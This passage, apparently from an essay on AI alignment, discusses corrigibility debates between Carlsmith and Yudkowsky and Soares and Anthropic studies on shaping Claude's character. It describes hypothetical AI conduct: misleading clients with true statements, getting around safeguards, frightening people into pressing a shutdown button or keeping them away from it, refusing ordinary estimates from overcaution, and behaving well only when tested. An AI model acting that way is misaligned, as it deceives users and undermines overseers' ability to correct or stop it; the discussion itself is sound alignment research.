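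Rules can also fail because a clever AI finds a way round them. If the bridge firm forbids its AI to lie, the AI may still mislead clients with true statements. This problem would also arise for an AI with human-like virtues if it wanted some outcome badly enough and had many ways to get it. Making a rule absolute creates other difficulties, since an AI obsessed with never lying might refuse to estimate a bridge's lifespan in case it was wrong. Carlsmith therefore thinks each rule needs a finite weight, large enough to outweigh the AI's reasons for seeking power but not so large that the AI becomes useless.

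Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that such a balance would survive much greater intelligence. In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, a page of their book's online supplement, they argue that solving hard problems means finding ways around obstacles, and that an AI could use the same kind of thinking to get around safeguards. They also expect training to produce something that only resembles corrigibility, and the difference to become more harmful as the AI gains power.

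They tried to describe a corrigible AI mathematically and kept running into trouble. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints parts of the supplement, explains one attempt. The AI gets points for following instructions until someone presses a button, then for shutting down cleanly. If the designers scale the points so that the AI expects 60 either way, it has no reason to interfere with the button. But if its project goes badly and it expects only 40 points from continuing, it has a reason to frighten someone into pressing it. If the project goes well and it expects 80, it has a reason to keep people away from the button.

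Carlsmith thinks this line of research has concentrated too much on agents that maximise a single score. An AI that rejected some actions because of the kind of actions they were would not compare the two totals, which answers the puzzle about the button. But the AI would still need a strong enough motive to reject those actions when it had a lot to gain from them.

Yudkowsky and Soares also reject the idea that AI is safe if it behaves strangely only in extreme cases. In *If current AIs are mostly weird in extreme cases, what’s the problem?*, they argue that almost every choice would be extreme for a superintelligence, because it would have options that no person or AI had ever had. They compare this to modern food, most of which would have been extreme to our distant ancestors.

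Carlsmith replies that the change need not be so sudden. Developers could make an AI more intelligent while it had no dangerous options, then test it at length before giving it any. They could also keep training it on the tasks it was actually doing. Whether alien motives are tolerable therefore depends partly on how gradually developers increase an AI's abilities, and competition may push them to go faster.

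One reader of Carlsmith's essay replied that people stick to moral rules largely because the human reward system makes it feel good to think of oneself as a good person. An AI trained mainly by rewarding results might treat a rule as an outside constraint and use its intelligence to get around it. On this view, the pride that Byrnes hopes to copy may be what makes a refusal reliable. Carlsmith's AI could then be hard to build without some counterpart to a human social feeling, even if its other motives were alien.

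### Attempts to shape Claude's character

Developers already try to give language models a good character, mainly through training text and examples rather than by designing innate drives. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested how well some of this training carries over to very different situations.

In one experiment on older Claude models, researchers trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This reduced the model's own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though it had been trained to give advice rather than to face dilemmas itself. Training models on stories about AIs that behave well, and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate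 audits.

The last result resembles Carlsmith's example of schmonesty. A model trained on the right answers may learn a rule that works only in similar cases, and training on the reasons behind those answers seems to carry over better to new cases. But the near-perfect score came from a single test of fictional dilemmas. The score also doesn't show whether the model acquired anything like sympathy or only a better understanding of how a good AI would act.

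Anthropic's wider experience has been less encouraging. Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a problem for both designs Byrnes describes. Sympathy that appears only in conversation wouldn't protect anyone while an AI worked alone for a week, and obedience that appears only when the AI expects a test wouldn't protect them either.
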